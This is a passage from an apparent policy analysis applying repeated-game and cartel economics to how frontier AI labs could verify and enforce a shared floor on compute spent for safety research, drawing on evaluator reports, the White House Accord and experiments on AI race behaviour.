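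Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closest to a public measure of safety effort. It covers how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic published a snapshot of these measures and said embedded evaluators would monitor them. If every lab regularly published its compute allocation and evaluators checked it, the labs would have something close to the lysine cartel's monthly sales reports.

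Rivals would still have to trust the evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A firm that depends on a lab for income might overlook a breach. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government money would be better and says it is paying directly because neither source exists yet.

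Evidence from another industry supports pooled funding. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

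Even a partly captured auditor could be worth having. The patience threshold is 0.80 when labs watch release dates. On the earlier formula for false alarms, a yearly audit that caught 90% of breaches and gave a false alarm 1% of the time would lower it to 0.63. If the auditor overlooked half of the breaches it would otherwise have reported, the threshold would be 0.78. The audit would then add little, but it would do no harm as long as the labs knew how often the auditor overlooked breaches. Labs that believed the auditor was diligent would be too confident that their rivals were keeping the floor.

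Gyges makes a broader case against METR. METR accepts no cash from AI companies but does accept free use of their models, which has a market value. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has about 35 employees, which Gyges considers far too few to watch a company with thousands, and Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time.

METR's record addresses part of this concern. In May, METR (2026) publicly judged the evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports inadequate and found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, although METR agreed that the risk was very low. In August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, which should allow it to hire and make it less dependent on any one company. Anthropic can still end the arrangement, and that problem is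 harder to solve. Amodei has since proposed a law that would include embedded evaluators, but a floor that depended on that law would no longer be purely voluntary.

A voluntary arrangement can still deter breaches if rivals treat a lab's withdrawal of evaluators' access as a warning sign. All the rivals would see the withdrawal at once, and a lab that expelled its evaluators shortly before a major training run would have trouble explaining why.

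### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of how much of what an evaluator learns reaches rivals. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

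The public received far less than METR saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could therefore tell rivals its conclusion and warn them that they couldn't check it.

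The assessment also showed that Anthropic had published less than it knew. The company's public report in August described a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was technically consistent with that number but understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

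Rivals could read this on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models concerned. Findings about OpenAI took about as long to become public. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. Bot Mutiny reported that the weaknesses they found were in the system as it stood on or before 21 July. A lag of three or four months is well within the nine months that labs with ρ = 0.45 could tolerate in the earlier example, even when a breach left a lasting lead.

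However, neither exercise measured safety effort. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, the figure that a safety floor would need. But Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic treats compute information in general as commercially sensitive, so a rival can't tell whether the company wanted to protect its secrets or disliked what the check might find.

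Inside access doesn't remove the noise either. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. If developers had agreed not to exceed 1.5 times the old pace, they could have argued about whether Anthropic had complied even if they had METR's data. An audit of compute should be more precise, at least for projects that are clearly one kind of research or the other.

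Anthropic said it made the redactions because the missing details could help others go faster, a reason any developer could give. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all. Anthropic's concern is reasonable. In the one-round race modeled by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that knew one another's capabilities took more risks, so publishing a lab's research methods and speed could make the race worse even as it made cheating easier to detect.

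### The White House Accord

More companies are due to get external auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Nvidia, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic signed on 29 September, along with OpenAI's president. The accord recommends that each company have internal controls on its models, a dedicated team to run those controls, an external auditor to verify that the controls work, and an independent board committee to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

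Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies later agreed on dates. By 31 December, each will form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

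In this arrangement, the auditor and the board see the evidence. None of the dated commitments requires a company to show an audit to its rivals, so one company's board could learn of a serious failure while the other five carried on as before. Rivals also can't calculate a detection lag, because the first audits have no date.

The audits will also examine controls rather than effort. A company with excellent controls against cyberattacks could pass its audit while spending 2% of its compute on safety research, and another could spend 25% and fail because one control didn't work. To enforce a floor, the companies would have to extend the audits to their compute accounts.

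Under the Accord, representatives of the companies are to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, much as the sugar refiners met to interpret their rules. They could use those meetings to define safety research and agree on what an auditor should report to the whole group.

### Making private findings public

In September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). He considered collective safety more important than getting an antitrust exemption first. A proposal then before Congress would have exempted the sharing of data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, but not the compute figures that labs would need to monitor a safety floor.

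In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doubts that private exchange is enough. Cotra finds that developers learn about one another mainly from published papers and reports, because sharing details privately is so difficult socially and legally. Published evidence reaches every rival at once and lets outside scientists judge whether an evaluator did a good job. Cotra adds that it is too early to talk of verification, because companies' current safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute.

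A pilot earlier in the year came closest to a common signal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The report assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies rather than the effort spent on reducing it, but labs could use the same arrangement for a safety floor. With one evaluator and one assessment period, they could compare the results directly, and none could choose a lenient auditor of its own.

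A shared evaluator would hold the secrets of every leading developer, which would make it an attractive target for spies. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

The evaluator could publish much less than METR tried to publish about Anthropic. To enforce a 25% floor, rivals need to know each quarter whether a lab met it, and a yes or no would barely help them train better models. If the evaluator announced the answers for all the labs on the same day, no lab would have to decide alone whether to act on a rumour. Outsiders would have to trust the verdict, however, which sacrifices the transparency that Cotra wants. The evaluator could preserve some of that transparency by publishing its rules for classifying projects while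 keeping the projects confidential. Labs would probably still dispute borderline cases, such as a training method that makes a model both more obedient and more capable.

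## Punishments large enough to deter and credible enough to carry out

Suppose a shared evaluator announces that lab A missed the 25% floor last quarter. Lab B has to respond so that A loses more than it gained by missing the floor. In most of the examples so far, B responds by racing forever, but a much shorter race would often be enough.

If the labs race for n periods and then return to the floor, A gains T − C from the breach and loses C − P in each of the next n periods. The breach does not pay if

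(C − P)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) ≥ T − C.

In the example the breach brings in 6 and each period of racing costs 4 before discounting, so one period is never enough.

| Discount factor δ | Shortest race that deters a breach |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 periods |
| 0.8 | 3 periods |
| 0.7 | 3 periods |
| 0.64 | 5 periods |
| 0.61 | 7 periods |
| 0.6 | Permanent |

These lengths assume that every breach is detected and that there are no false alarms. They also leave little room for error in the payoff estimates. At δ = 0.9, A loses 6.84 from a two-period race, so it would breach if doing so were worth 7 instead of 6. Since nobody has measured the payoffs, the labs would be wiser to threaten a three-period race, from which A would lose 9.76.

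### Short, harsh punishments

A punishment can also be worse than an open race while it lasts. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, treats an agreement as a set of paths. Everyone follows the main path until a player deviates, which starts that player's punishment path. If a player deviates from a punishment, a new punishment starts for that player. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that strategies of this restricted kind can sustain every outcome that any subgame-perfect equilibrium can.

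Suppose the labs can also sell access to their models below cost. If both do so for a period, each ends up with −2. If only one does, the other can earn at most 3. After a breach, both sell below cost for one period and then return to the floor. That period leaves A 12 worse off than under the agreement, so A has no incentive to breach for a gain of 6 if 6 ≤ 12δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. A lab that refused to sell below cost during the punishment would gain up to 5, by earning 3 instead of −2, but the punishment would then be repeated. Each lab therefore carries it out if 5 ≤ 12δ, or δ ≥ 0.42. Labs with a δ of 0.5 can sustain the floor this way, although the threat of a permanent race would require 0.6.

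Economists call this a stick and a carrot, because the players endure a bad period to get the cooperation that follows. Abreu worked out the idea for oligopolies in 1986, with a burst of overproduction as the stick. This kind of punishment lowers the threshold only if the labs can do something worse to each other than race, which they can't in the original example.

A price war would reduce the money available for safety, though it would not directly lower anyone's safety effort. It would also cost B as much as it cost A, so it is doubtful that B would go through with it.

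### The temptation to forgive

B earned 2 instead of 10 in the period when A breached, and racing cannot recover that loss. At δ = 0.9, a two-period race would cost each lab another 7.6. A therefore has good reason to propose skipping the race, and B to accept. The public, which would bear much of the added risk, would urge them to agree. But if A expects B to forgive a breach, the threat of a race does not deter A from breaching.

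Subgame perfection requires only that neither lab would gain by abandoning the punishment alone, so it does not rule out both labs agreeing to abandon it together. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, study this possibility by letting the players talk after a breach. They consider it inconsistent to assume that players who believe cooperation is possible would give it up for good because one of them once cheated.

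They therefore propose a stricter test. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that both players would prefer to replace with another from the same equilibrium. Grim trigger fails because after a breach both labs get 6 per period, instead of the 10 they got before it under the same plan. Racing from the start passes because it only leads to more racing. The test is called weak because it doesn't consider better plans outside the equilibrium, which the players might also think of.

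*Reneging and Renegotiation* models players who distrust the promises of anyone who has already cheated, which is a reason to take the harsher threats more seriously. In some games, this distrust allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach does. B might refuse A's offer to resume the floor because it expects A to breach again. But a new chief executive or auditor at an AI company could make a second promise more believable than the first, which would restore the case for forgiveness.

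### Penance instead of a race

The solution is a punishment that B would rather carry out than waive. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, a reply by Farrell and Maskin (1989), the cheater cooperates for a while as the other player defects. In the case of the two labs, A is the cheater, so it keeps the floor for one period while B ignores it. A gets 2 and B gets 16, and then both return to the floor.

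If A breaches now, it gains 6 and loses 8 in the following period, so it has no incentive to breach if 6 ≤ 8δ, or δ ≥ 0.75. A must also be willing to serve the penance. If it breaches again instead, it gets 6 rather than 2 but still has to serve the penance next period, so it complies if 4 ≤ 8δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. B has no reason to excuse A from the penance, because B earns 6 more during it than under the floor.

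Farrell and Maskin's general theorem follows the same logic. For patient players, the punishment of A must keep A's payoff below what it gets from cooperation, even if A responds as well as it can, and must leave B at least as well off as under cooperation. Here A can earn at most 6 while being punished, less than the 10 it gets from cooperation, and B earns 16. In a prisoner's dilemma the second requirement is met automatically, because a lab that punishes its rival earns T, the same payoff it would get from a breach. In many other games, including the standard model of two firms that choose how much to produce, the possibility of renegotiation does reduce the range of agreements that can last.

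The threshold of 0.75 is higher than grim trigger's 0.6 only because the penance lasts exactly one period. A two-period penance lowers the threshold to about 0.71. To lower it to 0.6, the labs could hold a public lottery after each period of penance, with a one-in-three chance that A must serve another. Van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, proved that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can survive renegotiation, at exactly the same discount factors as without it. Early notes on the subject had claimed that cooperation could not survive renegotiation.

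Penance would look fair, because A's breach gave it a lead and B's free period lets B catch up. It is also less dangerous than a race, though still not safe. In the earlier variation in which both labs contribute to safety research, the gap between capabilities and safety grows by 0.625 per period when one lab stops contributing and by 1 when both do. A one-period penance therefore adds 0.625 to the gap, compared with 2 for a two-period race.

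Unlike racing, penance would tempt B to accuse A of breaches that never happened, because B loses money when an accusation starts a race but earns an extra 6 when it starts a penance. The finding of a breach would therefore have to come from an evaluator that B does not control.

### When racing is a credible threat

A shared risk of disaster makes the threat to race less credible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm decides whether to race by comparing lost growth with reduced danger. Giving up one unit of capability lowers the logarithm of the firm's profits permanently by α, but it also lowers the firm's cumulative hazard by at most the maximum hazard divided by 1 − g, where g is the speed of safety progress.

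With α = 2 and g = 0.5, the greatest possible saving at a hazard of 0.9 is 1.8. That is less than 2, so a firm that sees its rival racing does best to race too, and the threat is credible. At a constant hazard of 1.2, which is above the upper cutoff, the saving can reach 2.4, and a threat of endless racing is not credible.

Fudenberg and Koh show that once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff, both firms can sustain pacing without the threat of punishment. Each can advance at the speed of safety progress whatever has happened before, because neither would gain from racing, even in secret.

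The threat to race is hardest to sustain between the cutoffs, where the firms depend on it but would both rather return to pacing once a race had begun. Two level firms would gain 4% by calling off a race at a hazard of 0.6, and 16% at 0.9. Firms are therefore more tempted to forgive as the hazard grows, and Fudenberg and Koh's grim-trigger equilibrium does nothing to prevent this. Their pacing strategy is less vulnerable because the rival races only until it has caught up.

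### How cartels punished, and why they failed

Cartels also had to choose between costly retaliation and milder punishments, and the successful ones mostly avoided price wars. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow 2006) surveys large samples of cartels and 19 industries that economists had studied in depth. Bromine producers usually settled violations by negotiating a payment from one firm to another. In the graphite electrode cartel of the 1990s, a firm caught cheating might have to give up sales elsewhere. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that an actual price war, as opposed to the threat of one, is rarely a sign of success.

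In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) analysed how long recent international cartels lasted. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, and those with a scheme for compensating members were less likely to. Some of this may be because the cartels that retaliated were already in trouble, since cartels retaliate only when they suspect cheating.

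In most of the large samples, cartels lasted between about four and eight years on average, and roughly five years is typical. Individual cartels varied widely. Of 42 international cartels that authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only a year, about twice as many lasted four to six years, and a few lasted for decades. The diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down. These samples are not random, because economists could study only cartels that were prosecuted or left surviving records. Still, if the shorter forecasts are right, a safety floor that lasted five years would outlast the contest.

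Cheating ended fewer cartels than theory might suggest. In the case studies, which covered 50 cartel episodes, Levenstein and Suslow attribute only three breakdowns to cheating. New competitors ended more than a third of the episodes, disputes over how to divide the gains ended about a quarter, and war and legal action together ended about another quarter. The large-sample studies attribute a much higher share, between 24% and 59%, to internal conflict, but they count cheating and open disagreement together.

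Cheating may have been rare because members expected to be punished for it, so its rarity doesn't show that punishment hardly matters. When war stopped German bromine producers from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow Chemical for breaking their agreement, and Dow promptly began selling in the regions it had left to them.

Many cartels failed over bargaining, and AI developers may also face this danger. A floor of 25% may suit a lab with plenty of compute but hurt one that is short of it, and terms that suit everyone may stop doing so within months. The longest-lived cartels could adjust their terms without renegotiating the whole agreement. Several also learned from failed attempts, which AI developers may not have time to do. Swedish brewers formed a cartel in 1894 after a decade of mostly unsuccessful talks, then a better organised one in 1906 that lasted 50 years.

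### Penalties aimed at the breacher

Compensation would work for labs in much the same way. Suppose A must pay B a fine of F in the period after a breach. The fine deters A if δF is at least 6, so at δ = 0.9 it must be at least about 6.7. A will pay up to 40 rather than lose the agreement, which leaves a wide margin. At δ = 0.6, the smallest fine that deters a breach and the largest that A would pay are both 10, so fines do not make the agreement sustainable for less patient labs. They do let both labs keep the floor throughout, and B has no wish to waive a payment it is about to receive. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) prove for a broad class of games that when players can make voluntary payments, the most effective punishments can always be a stick followed by a carrot.

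Each lab could leave a deposit with a trustee, so that a lab that breached the safety floor would not have to pay its penalty willingly. The trustee would give that lab's deposit to the other labs if the evaluator found a breach. But a trustee needs a contract that courts will uphold, and payments between competitors look very much like the side payments of a price cartel.

The table compares these penalties with others that labs, or people around them, could impose.

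| Penalty | Who pays | Who must act | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to racing | All the labs and the public | Rivals | Falls at every lab |
| Penance | The breacher | Rivals and the breacher | Falls at the rivals for a time |
| Loss of shared research | The breacher, and rivals that used its research | Rivals | Falls if the research concerned safety |
| Loss of compute | The breacher and its supplier | Chip makers and cloud companies | Slows the breacher |
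| Loss of contracts | The breacher and customers who must switch | Customers | Little direct effect |
| Forfeited deposit | The breacher | A trustee | None, or a gain if the money funds safety work |
| Public exposure | The breacher | Evaluators, staff or journalists | None directly |
| State sanction | The breacher | A government | Depends on the sanction |

Loss of compute would hurt most, since a lab breaches the floor to do more research. But the supplier would have to turn away a very large customer, and suppliers are not always neutral. Google sells computing capacity to Anthropic and competes with it, so other labs might doubt its motives if it cut Anthropic off. Public exposure takes little effort and needs no agreement, but how much it would hurt the breacher is uncertain. The 2024 reports about OpenAI's missing safety compute did not visibly slow the company's growth.

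*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models penalties that slow an unsafe developer but also slow the punisher somewhat, such as reporting misconduct and refusing to collaborate. Developers in the model tend to copy the strategy that has been earning more. Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and the prize for finishing first is very large. If the chance that an unsafe developer loses everything is between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would do better if all were safe. Adding developers that copy their rival's last move does not help, because matching a rival's unsafe behavior does not take the prize away from it.

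If a sanction halts both developers, safe development wins throughout that range. When the chance of losing everything is below 33%, fast, unsafe development is better for society in the model, and Han and colleagues warn that sanctions would only hold back innovation. This conclusion depends on their assumption that a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk. If others suffer too, sanctions are worth using at lower risks.

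### Withheld knowledge

Loss of shared research is the penalty with the most developed theory. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models two states racing towards a transformative form of AI. The leader offers to share an older discovery each time it makes a new one, provided the laggard does no research of its own. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the race resumes permanently. This would deprive the laggard of a steady supply of knowledge and the leader of a safe path to transformative AI.

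Paying the laggard to stay out of the race often works less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader only pays, the gap between them widens until the laggard can no longer race effectively, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still credibly threaten to return to the race.

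The laggard's threat to race must be neither too weak nor too strong. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the bargain, in which the leader shares discoveries to avoid a race, works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard would rather race if it is only one behind, and the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself if the gap is three or more. If losing the race were less damaging, the bargain would fail at every gap, because the leader would no longer fear a race enough to share.

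Perfect monitoring is not essential. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share one at fixed intervals. This deal may collapse through bad luck, because the laggard cannot tell a leader that has discovered nothing new from one that is holding back.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. States without them, several of which could have built a bomb within a decade, held out until the treaty also promised help with civilian nuclear technology. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers gave that help only to states that had joined non-proliferation agreements. One historian disputes that the treaty was meant as such a trade, and some studies find that states that received civilian help were more likely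 to seek weapons.

If labs punish a breach of the safety floor by withholding safety research or warnings about attacks, they make the offending lab's models more dangerous, and all labs share the risk. Withholding methods that make training cheaper would hurt the offending lab without that side effect. But the labs would first have to share those methods, which would speed up everyone's capability research.

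### When the state does the punishing

A floor stops being self-enforcing when labs would comply with it even if their rivals ignored breaches. With δ = 0.9, a government fine of 6.7 per breach is enough on its own to make labs comply, so the law enforces the floor.

Smaller sanctions deter a lab only if its rivals also threaten to respond. A state fine of 3, even if certain to be imposed, would not stop a lab that expected no other response. Added to the threat of a permanent race, the same fine lowers the required δ from 0.60 to about 0.53, which makes the agreement easier to keep, though it still depends on what the labs expect of one another.

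Laws against deceiving customers or investors would have a similar supporting role. A lab that publicly promised to keep to the safety floor and secretly broke it might face penalties for the false statement, but it could avoid them by announcing that it was leaving the agreement. Such laws therefore discourage secret breaches, while rivals would have to punish open ones themselves, which they can at least do immediately.

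### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Leading developers have written conditions about their rivals into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which safeguards their models need. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to lower its requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

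Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, the company might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Both companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

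Any such clause could deter a rival a little. In the two-lab example, A's payoff falls from 16 to 6 when B also stops keeping the floor. But these clauses read more like exits than threats. Each company left the decision to its own discretion, so a rival could not know what response to expect. None of the clauses said how a rival could get the company to reinstate its safeguards by restoring its own. A developer that had never promised anything could also trigger them, even though it had no agreement to lose.

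Exit clauses that let a lab lower its safeguards when a rival does can spread a single breach through a whole industry. If one lab drops its safeguards, a second may lower its own in response, and a third may then cite both to justify doing the same. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the offender would slow this decline, but it would also weaken the punishment.

The clauses also relax the wrong requirements. They let rivals weaken their protections against the theft or misuse of a model, which harms the public much more than the lab that breached the floor. A lab breaches a floor to gain speed, and it loses that advantage when its rivals speed up too. A clause meant to deter would therefore keep those protections in place and let rivals move a stated share of compute into capability research. This permission would begin with an evaluator's finding of a breach and end on a fixed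 date once the breacher had returned to the floor.

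## Unequal developers, group size and outsiders

Labs A and B have been interchangeable in most of the examples so far. Real developers differ in customers, compute and cash, so a threat that deters one may not deter another. Each lab i has its own version of the patience condition:

δᵢ ≥ (Tᵢ − Cᵢ)/(Tᵢ − Pᵢ).

The floor holds only if every lab meets its own condition, so whether it holds depends on the lab that finds this hardest, however patient the others are.

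### Leaders and laggards

Suppose A has most of the customers. Under the floor, A earns 14 and B earns 6, the same total as before. B has more customers to win, so it would gain 6 from a breach, while A would gain only 4. The table shows two possible outcomes of an open race, each with a total of 12.

| | C | T | P | Lowest sufficient δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The race narrows the gap** | | | | |
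| Leader A | 14 | 18 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Laggard B | 6 | 12 | 4 | 0.75 |
| **The race widens the gap** | | | | |
| Leader A | 14 | 18 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Laggard B | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0.50 |

If the race narrows the gap, B is harder to keep at the floor, because it loses only 2 per period if the floor collapses. If A's extra compute lets it extend its lead in a race, A loses little from a collapse and is the harder one to keep there. Labs with a δ of 0.7 could keep the floor in the second case but not in the first.

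Payments between the labs can even out their thresholds. In the first case, if A pays B 1.5 after every period in which both keep the floor, the thresholds become 0.55 and 0.56, both lower than the 0.6 that identical labs need. In the second case, the weaker lab would have to pay the stronger one, which would be much harder to defend in public. A lower floor for one lab could serve the same purpose.

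Differences in patience allow a similar bargain. If the labs have the original equal payoffs but B's δ is only 0.5, a payment of 1 per period from A is just enough to keep B in the agreement, and A will make it if its δ is at least 0.7. *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu, 2024) derives a path for price cartels in which the less patient firms start with the largest market share and gradually cede it to the more patient ones. A lab short of cash might likewise accept a floor that started low and rose later.

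Another remedy is to limit what any lab can gain by breaching the safety floor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement between states is more stable when defecting first adds less to a state's chance of winning the race.

A leader may also have to wait for its rival, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, where it gives up part of its advantage while the other firm catches up. With their usual parameter values (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5) and a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader that is level with safety will wait only if its lead is below 0.29 units of full-speed progress. If one unit is a year, that is three and a half months, and the rival needs seven months to close the gap. At a hazard of 0.6, the leader will give up a lead of at most about 16 days. Once the hazard reaches 1, it will wait however far ahead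 it is.

### How people behave when they fall behind

These calculations assume that labs weigh their profits correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each company chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The payoffs per round were those quoted earlier from *Humans Are More Diverse*, so Unsafe always paid more. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

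The company in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, or half of that if it tied. But a winner could then lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A company that lost the race did not face this risk.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, from the second round onward. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%.

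Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. Participants did not play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and their attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often they played Unsafe. The researchers added the 10% version later.

The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, so they are hypotheses for further testing. The clearest is that players tended to match their rivals. In the fullest statistical model, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round has a coefficient of 0.61 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8 for a player who had just played Safe. However, in the preregistered model, which allows for some pairs being generally more unsafe than others, the coefficient is only 0.28 (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent matching may reflect differences between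 pairs.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often (coefficient of −0.30 per step ahead, p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the player's first choice, the coefficient is −0.24 and no longer significant (p = 0.11). After choosing Unsafe themselves, players were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

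Unlike AI companies, the participants earned only a few pounds, faced one anonymous rival for about ten rounds and had no agreement to keep. Only the winner risked a setback, whereas a serious AI accident could hurt every developer. Mutual Unsafe play also paid more per round than mutual Safe play, so matching an Unsafe rival was hardly a punishment. Every version of the experiment included a rival, so it can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. The most useful result for a safety floor is that participants tended to match their rival's choices. Among developers, this tendency would help to deter breaches, but it could also let a false alarm start a race.

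### The evolutionary model behind the experiment

The experiment is based on a model that Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts published in 2020, which also underlies the work on penalties described earlier. The developers in the model copy successful developers instead of calculating what to do, and each follows one policy, Safe or Unsafe, for a whole race. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) summarises the model's three ranges of risk.

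The borders between them are easy to derive when the prize is very large. Let Unsafe development be s times as fast as Safe development, and let p be the chance that an unsafe winner loses everything. Two safe developers each get half a prize on average. Two unsafe ones finish s times as fast, so in the same time each gets s(1 − p)/2 on average. Society therefore prefers safety if p exceeds 1 − 1/s.

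To see which policy spreads, suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. Safe development earns half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, or 1/4 on average. Unsafe development earns s(1 − p) against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one, or 3s(1 − p)/4 on average. Unsafe development therefore spreads if p is below 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, these formulas give the 33% and 78% mentioned earlier, the limits of the range in which unsafe development spreads but leaves everyone worse off than if all developed safely.

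In the 2021 paper's model, developers choose whether to commit to acting safely. If two developers agree to do so, one that breaks the agreement suffers a penalty that slows it down. A developer that refuses to commit can act unsafely without penalty, but most of those willing to commit then act unsafely towards it too. In the simulations, this arrangement produces more safety in the middle range than penalties alone, and it leaves developers free to take risks where the danger is low.

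The arrangement works only if each agreement is between two developers. A lab in a group can't keep a 25% floor towards the other members and drop it towards everyone else, because it has only one compute budget.

### Whether a larger group helps

Economists usually expect a cartel to become harder to sustain as it grows. Suppose n equal firms sell identical products and together earn a profit of Π per period at the agreed price. Each gets Π/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole Π for one period, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. The firm stays loyal if

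(Π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

In the earlier model with a variable floor, the result goes the other way. Extend it to n developers by giving each the benefit of everyone's safety effort, minus the cost of its own, sᵢ²/2. As with two labs, a developer left to itself chooses s = 1. For a floor of s, the payoffs are

- C = ns − s²/2 if all keep it,
- T = (n − 1)s + 1/2 for a developer that drops to 1 while the others keep it,
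- P = n − 1/2 if all drop to 1.

Subtracting gives T − C = (s − 1)²/2 and T − P = (n − 1)(s − 1), so the condition is

δ ≥ (s − 1)/[2(n − 1)].

With n = 2, this is the formula for two labs.

| Developers | Price cartel | Floor of 2 | Jointly best floor (s = n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

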